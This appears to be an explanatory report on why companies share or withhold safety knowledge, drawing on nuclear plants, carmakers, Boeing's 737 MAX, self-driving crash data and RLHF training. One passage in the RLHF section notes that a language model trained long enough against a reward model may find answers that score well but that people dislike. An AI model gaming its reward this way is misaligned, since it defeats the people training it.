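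Deregulation also tested operators' willingness to share less than it might seem, because nuclear plants took few sales from each other even in a competitive market. Once a reactor is running, its fuel is so cheap that the owner wants to sell all the electricity it can produce. When one reactor produces more, it mostly replaces electricity from coal and gas.

Some rough arithmetic shows how little a company would lose by helping a rival. Davis and Wolfram describe a typical 2,000-megawatt plant that earns about $840 million a year when it runs 80% of the time, and about $52 million more when it runs 85%. Suppose that one company taught a rival with an identical plant how to make this improvement, and that the extra electricity lowered the market price by 0.2% (an invented figure). The company would lose 0.2% of $840 million, or about $1.7 million, while its rival would gain about 30 times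 as much. In the earlier illustration with two AI companies, by contrast, every dollar of profit one company lost went to the other.

A company that owned ten such plants would lose about $17 million, so large owners had more reason not to share what they had learned. Operating skill had also become useful for buying reactors, since a company could afford to pay more for a reactor if it could run it better than the current owner.

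### Why INPO kept its reports from the public

INPO gave its reports to every utility in the industry, but it fought for years to keep them from the public. According to the Department of Justice, a consumer organisation called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for a set of INPO reports in 1984 under the Freedom of Information Act. The reports covered safety events at plants, and INPO had given them to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC didn't publish them. The NRC refused the request, citing the law's exemption for confidential commercial information.

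Under a 1974 test that courts applied at the time, commercial information that a company had given to the government was confidential if releasing it would make such information harder for the government to get in future, or would seriously harm the company's competitive position. INPO and the NRC relied on the first ground. INPO's investigators encouraged staff to criticise themselves and their colleagues, which helped to uncover the root causes of an event. INPO and the NRC argued that people would be less candid if the public could read the reports. INPO added that it would stop giving the reports to the NRC voluntarily.

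The consumer organisation had some good replies. Plants already had to file public reports about safety events. These reports often revealed human error, and even INPO and the NRC accepted that they were truthful. Workers had more to fear from their employers than from the public, and their employers could already read INPO's reports. The NRC could also use its legal powers to demand the information.

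The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still ruled for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990). The judge accepted that no one could prove in advance whether people would become less candid. But INPO and the NRC both believed they would, and he expected publication to turn the two organizations from collaborators into "wary allies" at best.

The full appeals court went further in August 1992. It decided that the exemption covers any commercial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and wouldn't normally publish, according to ELR's digest of the ruling, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). Four judges dissented, partly because the rule applied regardless of what the information was about.

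The Supreme Court replaced this framework in 2019, in a case about shops that accept food stamps. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance that it will too. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required. The same test applies whether companies must hand over the information or volunteer it, and it does not require showing that publication would harm the company's competitive position.

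Secrecy meant that people living near nuclear plants did not receive some of the warnings that utilities did. GAO found that over about two years the NRC had decided roughly 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. These cases were few compared with the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, but GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the same problem.

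The NRC's access was also limited. Its inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations, but they weren't supposed to take copies of them or base regulatory action on them. INPO wanted utilities to be open with each other, and it treated the public, and to some extent the regulator, as threats to that openness.

### Why oil companies would find INPO harder to copy

The oil spill commission recommended that offshore oil companies create a safety institute, but *Lessons Learned* gives several reasons why they couldn't simply copy INPO. Nuclear utilities run a few well-known designs at fixed sites, while offshore companies range from global corporations to small independents and drill in new places with new technology. Michael Bromwich, who led the US agency that regulated offshore drilling, pointed out that an inspector on loan from a competitor might therefore see a company's secret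 equipment or methods. Inspectors would also have far more operations to cover, and companies would want assurances that cooperating on safety wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but even he seemed to doubt that every part of INPO would suit an industry whose technology was changing quickly.

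## When have carmakers and aircraft makers competed on safety?

Airlines and nuclear operators mostly avoided competing on safety, but carmakers have sometimes advertised it to win buyers from rivals. Ford made the best-known early attempt, and for years the car industry treated it as proof that advertising safety doesn't work.

### Ford's 1956 safety package

In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 cars with safety features it called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash, and a mirror with a backing to hold broken glass. Buyers could pay $16 extra for padding on the dashboard and sun visors, or $25 for padding and seat belts. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it to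 promote safety. Dealers received brochures that compared photographs of crashed Fords with photographs of crashed Chevrolets.

Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, advertised power and styling and sold more cars. In January 1956 Ford's top management ordered the publicity staff to play down safety, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

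Ford's sales figures don't show that its 1956 safety campaign drove customers away. Its factory sales fell by 25.5% that year, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Buyers ordered the padding on 45% of 1956 Fords, while automatic transmission, later one of Ford's most popular options, had reached only 25% in its first year. Somewhere between 11% and 14% of buyers ordered seat belts, and Ford ran short because it needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers that had been making about 50 a month for it. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little evidence that the campaign lost Ford customers, though it suggests most buyers ignored it.

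That doesn't show that safety sold cars. The campaign may have prevented a worse result, since Ford had hardly changed its styling that year and Chevrolet had. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars, but they were judging their own division's work. Most buyers also left the belts off. An earlier trial by Nash, a smaller carmaker, had gone much worse. Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

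Ford's campaign changed what its rivals offered. GM had said it wouldn't sell seat belts, but by late autumn 1955 it was selling them as an option. Ralph Nader, the car safety campaigner, wrote that GM executives also pressed Ford to stop, because they thought talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. If Nader is right, GM wanted carmakers not to compete on safety, much as airlines later agreed not to. Restraint of this kind can lead to antitrust cases, as carmakers found. But the airlines also shared safety information, whereas GM had refused to help pay for Cornell University's research into how people are injured in car crashes. Ford and Chrysler gave that research $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half of the project's budget. Ford was therefore competing hardest on safety while helping to pay for research that its rivals could use.

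### What Volvo gave away with its seat belt

In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt, which crosses the chest as well as the lap. Volvo first fitted it only to cars for its home market. By 1963 every Volvo had front seat belts, and the company let other carmakers use the design for free, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. The US patent dates from July 1962, when Volvo had already been using the belt for three years, ahead of its competitors (Berg 2022, *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent*).

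When Volvo let rivals use its three-point belt patent for free, it gave up royalties and the right to stop them from fitting the belt. It gave up no secret, because anyone who sat in a Volvo could see how the belt worked, and a patent has to describe the invention publicly anyway. Volvo still got credit for the belt. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* says that the free patent established Volvo as a leader in safety technology. Volvo Cars' marketing page *A heritage of safety innovations* claims that waiving the patent rights has saved over a million lives. Nobody knows how many cars this reputation has sold, but Volvo has been telling the story for decades, presumably because it thinks customers care.

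In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the three-point belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. According to Lemelson-MIT, the study helped persuade the US and other governments to require the belt. Volvo still stood out as the belt's inventor after other cars had it too. A company can therefore gain from sharing a valuable safety method, provided customers know where it came from.

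### Crash tests gave buyers something to compare

Car buyers in 1956 had no good way to tell a strong seat belt from a weak one, because any company could claim that its belt was better. Ronan reports that Consumers Union, which evaluates products for the public, tested 39 brands that year and found that 26 failed its minimum standards, including belts that Chevrolet and Packard sold as options.

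Crash-test ratings largely solved this problem. The US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, and NHTSA now gives new cars up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit set up by insurers, grades cars from "good" to "poor" on each of several tests and names the best ones Top Safety Picks. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2019), American companies spent millions trying to end the government's programme, even though their cars initially did best in it, while Japanese companies redesigned their cars and overtook them. The federation is an advocacy group, and it says its figure for the Japanese companies' spending is a guess.

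The evidence on how buyers respond is better. For *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, Cicchino (2013) surveyed Subaru and Jeep dealers after IIHS gave the Subaru Forester a top award and the Jeep Patriot its lowest grade. Subaru dealers reported selling 14% more Foresters in the week after the announcement than in the week before, while sales of the Patriot fell slightly. However, the comparison covers only one week after the announcement, and IIHS was studying the effect of its own ratings.

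Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used new-car registrations in Texas to estimate how the IIHS Top Safety Pick award affects demand. IIHS changes the award's requirements almost every year, so a car can miss the award when another with identical test results won it in a less strict year. Duong and Scott compared such cars because safe cars may sell well simply by being well made, which would distort a comparison of all winners with all non-winners. They found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%. Some of that increase probably came from carmakers and dealers advertising the award.

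Manufacturers responded even more clearly to the small overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012. In this test, only the front corner of the car on the driver's side hits a barrier, at 40 miles per hour. IIHS rated about 10% of the first cars it tested good and 40% poor. By 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. By 2023 virtually every car did. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that a driver in a good-rated car is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a poor-rated one, after adjusting for factors including the car's weight and the driver's age and sex. The figure covers all frontal crashes because federal records don't identify the kind that the test imitates.

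But manufacturers improved what the test measured. In 2016 IIHS crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on that side than on the driver's, and the car would have been rated poor. This wasn't simply cheating, because IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that meant fixing more models quickly. Some companies improved their passenger airbags once they knew that IIHS might rate that side too, according to an IIHS engineer cited in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017).

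Simple ratings also weaken carmakers' incentive to exceed the standard for the top grade. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, found that buyers responded to the IIHS award and not to the more detailed results behind it. On their estimates, cars without the award had about 10 driver deaths per million vehicles every three months, cars with it had about 8, and the safest car, which got the same award, had 5.5. They calculated that publishing a precise score would reduce deaths by 7.4% as buyers switched to safer cars, or by 5.2% if carmakers adjusted their prices in response.

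### Do aircraft makers really not sell safety?

Higgins asks when anyone last saw an airline advertise that it was safer than a rival. Airlines lose little by not making this claim, since passengers couldn't check it. He puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. When fatal crashes are that rare, an airline that hasn't had one may just have been lucky, not safer than its rivals.

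Aircraft makers, unlike carmakers, sell to airlines, which employ engineers and pilots who can judge a design. Boeing used its film of the blade tests to sell the 707. Manufacturers also charge extra for some safety equipment. MIT Technology Review's *Boeing sold two safety features on its 737 Max planes as extras*, citing the New York Times, calls this practice "rife" in the industry.

The 737 MAX made this practice notorious. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose to measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Software called MCAS could automatically push the nose down to prevent this. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March. Both aircraft had received faulty data from their sensors.

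Two cockpit displays could have helped pilots notice a faulty sensor. The angle-of-attack indicator is a dial that shows the measured angle. The "disagree" alert is a message that appears when the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its September 2020 final report that only the dial was optional, although Bangkok Post's *Doomed jets lacked 2 features Boeing sold as extras*, a reprint of a New York Times story, described both as optional. The alert was standard, but it didn't work on aircraft without the dial. Fewer than 20% of the aircraft Boeing delivered before the first crash had the dial, and neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought it.

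Boeing had asked for the alert to be linked to the dial in January 2014, but that November it told its software supplier to keep them separate. In July 2015 the supplier changed the software to fix another fault, which made the alert depend on the dial again. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing. When it discovered the problem in August 2017, it decided that safety wasn't affected and postponed the repair until 2020. One employee wanted to send pilots a bulletin so that they would "know what they may be missing", but Boeing didn't send one. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with an alert that didn't work, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working.

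Indonesia's investigators concluded that the missing alert denied the Lion Air crew valid information and significantly reduced their awareness of what was happening. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert wasn't critical to safety, although the FAA added that it had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. The day before the crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, also without the alert, but landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the motor that was pushing the nose down. The alert would probably have helped the crew that crashed to work out what was wrong, but nobody can know whether it would have saved them. Knowing that the previous crew had cut the power might also have helped them, but that crew's captain left it out of his maintenance log entry.

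After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sped up the repair, and the FAA approved it in February 2019. The New York Times reported that Boeing would make the alert standard on all new 737 MAX aircraft and keep selling the dial as an option. Congress later passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to strengthen the FAA's oversight of manufacturers. Three members of the House, DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton, then wrote to the FAA asking for a fuller account of Boeing's actions over the alert.

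This case shows that manufacturers can sell safety equipment as an optional extra when no rule requires it, and that most customers may decline to buy it, though Boeing and Airbus weren't trying to outdo each other on safety here. The airlines also didn't know when they chose that the dial was the only way to get a working alert. Even expert buyers can't favor safer products if the seller withholds the relevant facts.

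### Which kinds of safety sell

Even when buyers can compare products, competition can reward carmakers for moving danger onto other people, because buyers mostly pay for their own protection. A heavier car, for example, protects the people inside it but endangers everyone else. Duong and Scott estimate that when two cars collide, an extra 1,000 pounds in one raises the risk of a death in the other by about 31%. Frontal crash tests leave out this effect because they simulate a collision between two cars of equal weight. Ratings that included weight would describe the buyer's own risk more accurately, but Duong and Scott calculate that buyers would then respond to each other by choosing heavier cars, and that the extra deaths could cost up to $215 million.

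Legal requirements also matter, because a company can't win many customers with a feature that every rival has to include. In the US, seat belts went from an unusual option to a legal requirement in little more than ten years, so a carmaker that wanted to compete on safety had to offer something else. The European Commission's *Consumer information* says that ratings encourage manufacturers to go beyond what the law demands. But ratings also stop helping carmakers stand out when nearly every one gets the top grade, so it helps that IIHS keeps making its award harder to win.

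### Why the leader might keep quiet

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker sells 100,000 of a model each year and earns $2,000 on each. If a safety award raises sales by 11%, the carmaker sells 11,000 more cars and earns another $22 million a year. That is a good reason to spend money on a stronger cabin, and also a reason not to explain to a rival how to build one. If the explanation helped the rival win the award too and take back half of the extra sales, the carmaker would lose $11 million a year.

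The sharing condition compares a loss like this with what the company loses when a rival has an accident. That second loss was large for airlines and nuclear operators, but it's close to zero for a carmaker, since people who read about a fatal crash in a Toyota don't stop buying Fords. Carmakers therefore have much less reason to help each other, even though far more people die in cars than in airliners.

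How long a leader can keep its advantage depends on how easily rivals can copy it. Volvo's belt was in plain view, but IIHS found that carmakers often strengthened the cabin by changing the material or adding a few millimetres of thickness, which IIHS engineers couldn't detect by looking. A rival could still find these changes by buying the car and cutting it up. The evidence that carmakers had a motive for secrecy is clearer than the evidence that they kept any particular method secret for long. Nearly all of them had solved the small overlap problem within about ten years. They could do this without sharing their methods because IIHS gave them all the same test and published the results, though each company may have had to repeat work that another had done.

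The company that leads on safety could keep its advantage longer if its product is harder to take apart and copy. A self-driving car's safety depends heavily on software and driving data that a rival can't get by buying the car. An AI company that sells its models partly on their safety could have a similar advantage, because rivals can't get its training methods by buying access to the models.

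## Why do self-driving car companies keep crash data to themselves?

The driver of a self-driving car is a machine-learning system. Engineers train it on recordings of traffic, look for situations it handles badly, and train it again. A company that explains why its car hit a cyclist is therefore describing a flaw in its product, and perhaps how to fix it, whereas an airline that explains why its crew forgot the flaps reveals little about the service it sells. That makes the self-driving car industry a closer precedent for AI than aviation or nuclear power.

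Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations about why companies so rarely share records of crashes and near misses. The interviews took place by video in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes each. Six interviewees worked for established carmakers or a supplier, and the other six specialised in self-driving technology, including a university professor. The researchers found them through professional contacts because companies guard their intellectual property too closely for open recruitment to work. Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes, without starting from a fixed theory. They also traced how the interviewees collected, organised and used their data.

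Twelve interviews can show what reasons people give, but not how common each reason is. The interviewees were mostly engineers and researchers, not the executives and lawyers who would presumably approve releasing the data. They also gave a Western view, and people willing to discuss this work with outsiders may be more open than their colleagues.

### Why privacy and cost seemed solvable

All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One complained that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over".

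Sharing the recordings raises privacy concerns because they show people in the street, but most of the interviewees already blurred people's faces, and some companies had stronger tools. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies may sometimes use privacy as an excuse not to share. The recordings are also enormous and expensive to move. Companies already deal with this by keeping only what they need, combining records into summaries, or processing data where they store it, and interviewees thought the same methods would work for sharing.

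Competition was harder to get around, because the interviewees wanted to protect the data that would help another company most. One said "The data is the new gold" and thought the first company to develop a solution would be the first to reach the market. Several were more willing to share with universities than with other companies. Sharing with a university would raise the same privacy problem and much the same cost, but universities don't compete with car companies, which suggests that competition was the main obstacle.

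Labelling the data adds to its value. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people in the US labelling recordings. A company that has paid for that work has a reason not to give the labelled data to other companies for free.

### What crash data reveals

Interviewees named four kinds of knowledge that a rival could extract from crash and near-miss data.

- How the company defines safety. The industry has no standard list of dangerous situations, so each company decides what to look for. One team had worked out that after a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, the rider would probably be lying on the ground. It therefore used a person on the ground as a sign of this kind of event.
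- How its machine-learning infrastructure works. The format and labels of the data give clues about the models that will use it, and the recordings can reveal how the sensors work. Some data comes from prototypes that the company hasn't released.
- Where its system fails. Engineers collect extra examples of whatever their model gets wrong, so the contents of the dataset point to its weaknesses.
- Who might be liable. Many recordings show human drivers breaking the law, for instance by using their phones. Interviewees worried that releasing them would raise difficult questions about blame, and that drivers might stop allowing companies to collect their data.

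A company would worry about liability even if it had no competitors, so competition doesn't explain all of the secrecy.

### How near misses tell a rival what to train on

Suppose a company shares 1,000 labelled near misses, and 150 have the label "person lying in the road". The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the working methods that interviewees described.

1. The rival reads the list of labels and finds a category it had never searched for. It searches its own stored recordings and discovers a few cases it had overlooked.
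2. It notices that the category makes up 15% of the set, far more than anyone would meet in ordinary driving. The first company must have gone looking for these cases, probably because its own cars handled them badly. The rival moves the problem up its list.
3. It runs its model on the 150 recordings and sees where the model fails.
4. It works out why, adds more examples of those situations to the training data, trains the model again and repeats the test. One interviewee described this cycle as a big part of her job. If the rival needs still more examples, it can stage them on a test track or simulate them.

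If a car comes across a person lying in the road once every 2 million miles, the rival would have had to drive 300 million miles to collect 150 cases itself. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

Sharing only the labels, without the recordings, wouldn't protect a company much. A rival would lack the recordings, but it would still know what to look for and could build its own examples. Many interviewees said that identifying a problem often takes more time and money than solving it. Aviation's method of removing names wouldn't work as well here, because the sensitive part is the description of what went wrong.

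Sharing crash data would also make the rival's cars less likely to run over somebody lying in the road, which is the purpose of sharing it. In this example, the technical knowledge behind safety and capability overlaps almost completely, since the same lesson prevents a death and improves the product.

It is less clear how much rivals would gain in practice. None of the interviewees reported using outside crash or near-miss data to design their systems, and data from one company's sensors may not suit another's. Recordings of common situations are probably of little use to rivals, because every company driving in the same city already has its own. One interviewee said that everybody thinks they have a unique advantage, and guessed that everybody hopes to have the only dataset with the secret in it. If many of them are wrong, companies are overestimating how much sharing would hurt their competitive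 position.

### The same argument in court

In 2021 somebody asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles for Waymo's application to deploy self-driving cars. Waymo agreed to release parts of it and sued to keep the rest secret, including details of how its cars carry out basic driving tasks. The Verge Today reports that Waymo also objected to revealing how it analyses crashes, because this "could provide strategic insight to Waymo's competitors". Sacramento County Superior Court sided with Waymo in a tentative ruling (*Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles*, 2022), but the department didn't oppose Waymo and the person who wanted the documents never appeared.

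Tesla has fought a longer case over crash data from its driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need human supervision. Carmakers must report crashes involving such systems to NHTSA, the road safety regulator. Electrek reports that Tesla had most of its crash data redacted, while other carmakers did not. The Washington Post sued for the records. According to Newsio, Tesla replied that competitors could use them to find the strengths and weaknesses of its features and improve their own.

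In April 2026 a federal judge found that disclosing Tesla's descriptions of crashes, and the hardware and software versions involved, would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA hadn't shown the same for data about the conditions in which Tesla's driving systems are designed to operate, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). A month earlier, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep information about eight reported incidents confidential.

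The law protects commercial secrets but not reputations, so a company in these cases would argue that its rivals might benefit from disclosure even if it mainly feared bad publicity. The explanation is more believable because the anonymous interviewees, who had less reason to disguise their motives, also gave it.

### What Waymo publishes

Waymo does publish a lot of safety data. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent.

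Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers. It counts its own from reports that a federal order requires it to file, and the human ones from police records. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows that Waymo is safer than the average driver, but not that it is safer than a careful one.

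An independent study supports the main result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's rate for all crashes was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's public data helps outsiders judge its driving without showing rivals how to match it. Anyone can download the mileage for each city and the outcome of each crash. The figures show that 88 of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where human drivers would have had about 169. They don't include what the car's sensors recorded, how the software misjudged the situation or which training examples fixed the problem.

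Waymo gave up little secrecy by publishing its crash counts, because it had to report those crashes anyway. Its main voluntary contributions were the analysis and the mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The figures also advertise the service, as a good crash-test rating advertises a car, so a company with a worse record has less reason to publish. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that insurers still want credible data on the causes of crashes and the cost of repairs before they price automated driving differently.

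### How carmakers pool driver-assistance data

Carmakers share more data about driver assistance. In 2018 a group of them joined NHTSA in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which is modeled on the airlines' data-sharing system, ASIAS. MITRE, the non-profit that manages the airlines' data, also manages the data for PARTS.

Each carmaker tells MITRE which vehicles have which safety features, NHTSA supplies police crash reports, and MITRE matches the two. As in ASIAS, each company can compare itself with the average but can't see a rival's figures. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains that every member, including the regulator, has one vote and that all must agree before a study goes ahead. The government pays for everything, and members can leave at any time.

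The second study, in January 2025, used data from nine carmakers with about 80% of the US market. It covered 98 million vehicles and about 21 million crashes, from which MITRE identified 2.1 million relevant crashed vehicles. WardsAuto reports that automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when the driver doesn't react, cut rear-end crashes by 46% for cars built in 2015–2017 and 52% for those built in 2021–2023. The version that detects pedestrians cut frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by 9%.

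Employees of rival companies also work on the analysis. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) lists contributors from Ford, Honda, Stellantis and several other companies, and a General Motors employee and someone from NHTSA led the methods group together.

A neutral operator makes it easier for carmakers to take part, but the choice of data probably matters more. The carmakers provide equipment lists, which a buyer could often find in a car's specification, and the crash records come from the police. Nobody submits camera recordings or a list of situations that confuse the software. A carmaker that reads the results learns that emergency braking works and that pedestrian detection needs improvement, but not how a rival's system recognises a pedestrian. Members also can't use the averages to claim their brakes are better than a competitor's.

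This protection limits what engineers can learn from PARTS. Its results can persuade a carmaker to install a feature in more cars, but an engineer trying to fix the feature would want details of its failures, which carmakers don't share. Sandhaus and colleagues propose that companies share in tiers, releasing the knowledge that is essential for safety and keeping their design methods private. In the near-miss example, however, the knowledge essential for safety was also the most useful to the rival.

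PARTS doesn't cover self-driving cars yet, although NHTSA hopes it will one day. For now, regulators mostly get data from these companies by requiring it. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy cars without manual controls on condition that it keeps reporting data, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

Reporting to a regulator doesn't necessarily help other companies avoid the same mistake. Earlier that month, the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal: *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Unless the companies start pooling their recordings, each will presumably have to collect its own examples of fire engines and ambulances to train on.

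## Do RLHF and reward models also make AI systems more capable?

People who doubt that AI companies can share safety knowledge often argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models both safer and more capable, just as a recording of a near miss can teach a self-driving car both to avoid a death and to drive better. "More capable" can mean three things. Training may give a model a new ability. It may make an existing ability easier for users to access, so that the right answer turns up on the first attempt instead of the fiftieth. Or it may raise the model's commercial value, for instance by letting a cheaper model do the same job. There is good evidence that RLHF makes existing abilities easier to access and raises commercial value, but much less evidence that it creates new abilities.

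### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word on an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably do what users ask. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, for a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers for the model to imitate. RLHF itself then took three steps.

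1. Collect comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.
2. Train a reward model. This second model reads a request and an answer and outputs a number, r, which should be higher for answers that people prefer.
3. Train the language model. It answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

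In the second step, training reduces this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first answer. If the person does, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person prefers the second answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training corrects the scores by more.

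The third step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of people's judgement. A language model that trains against it for long enough may find answers that score well and that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. The model learns to maximise

r − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer at the start).

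If the model has become 20 times as likely to give some answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With β set to 0.1 (an invented value), the penalty is 0.3, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer scores at least 0.3 higher than the alternatives.

These formulas contain nothing specific to safety. What the model learns depends on the preferences of the people making the comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harm. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness set did worse than chance at judging harm, and those trained only on the harm set did worse than chance at judging helpfulness. A language model trained only to be helpful was also much easier to provoke into harmful answers. RLHF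 is therefore general know-how for shaping a model's behaviour, and most of what is specific to safety is in the comparisons.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

Most claims about RLHF and capability still come from the experiments that made RLHF famous, which researchers ran on models far weaker than today's.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Their motive was partly safety, since a formula that only roughly captures a goal can reward behaviour nobody wants. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true score. The results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The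 researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make.

The backflip was a new ability, because the robot's controller started out untrained and everything it could do had to come from the feedback. A language model has already been trained on much of the internet before RLHF, so it is harder to tell whether the feedback added a new ability or brought out one the model already had.

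InstructGPT brought the method to a commercial product. Contractors compared its answers with GPT-3's on requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take 3 points.

This was a large gain in commercial value because small models are much cheaper to run. Training the largest InstructGPT also took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an MIT Media Lab alumnus wrote that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested".

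The result was also evidence that RLHF made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from not needing such a prompt. GPT-3 could also answer questions about computer code or follow instructions in other languages, but less reliably than InstructGPT. The smaller InstructGPT was better at applying its knowledge to what people wanted, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3.

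The safety gains were more modest. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no less without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it produced considerably more. InstructGPT had mainly become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and during training the contractors had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm.

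The training also lowered InstructGPT's scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common-sense test (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of the original next-word training into the third step. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three.

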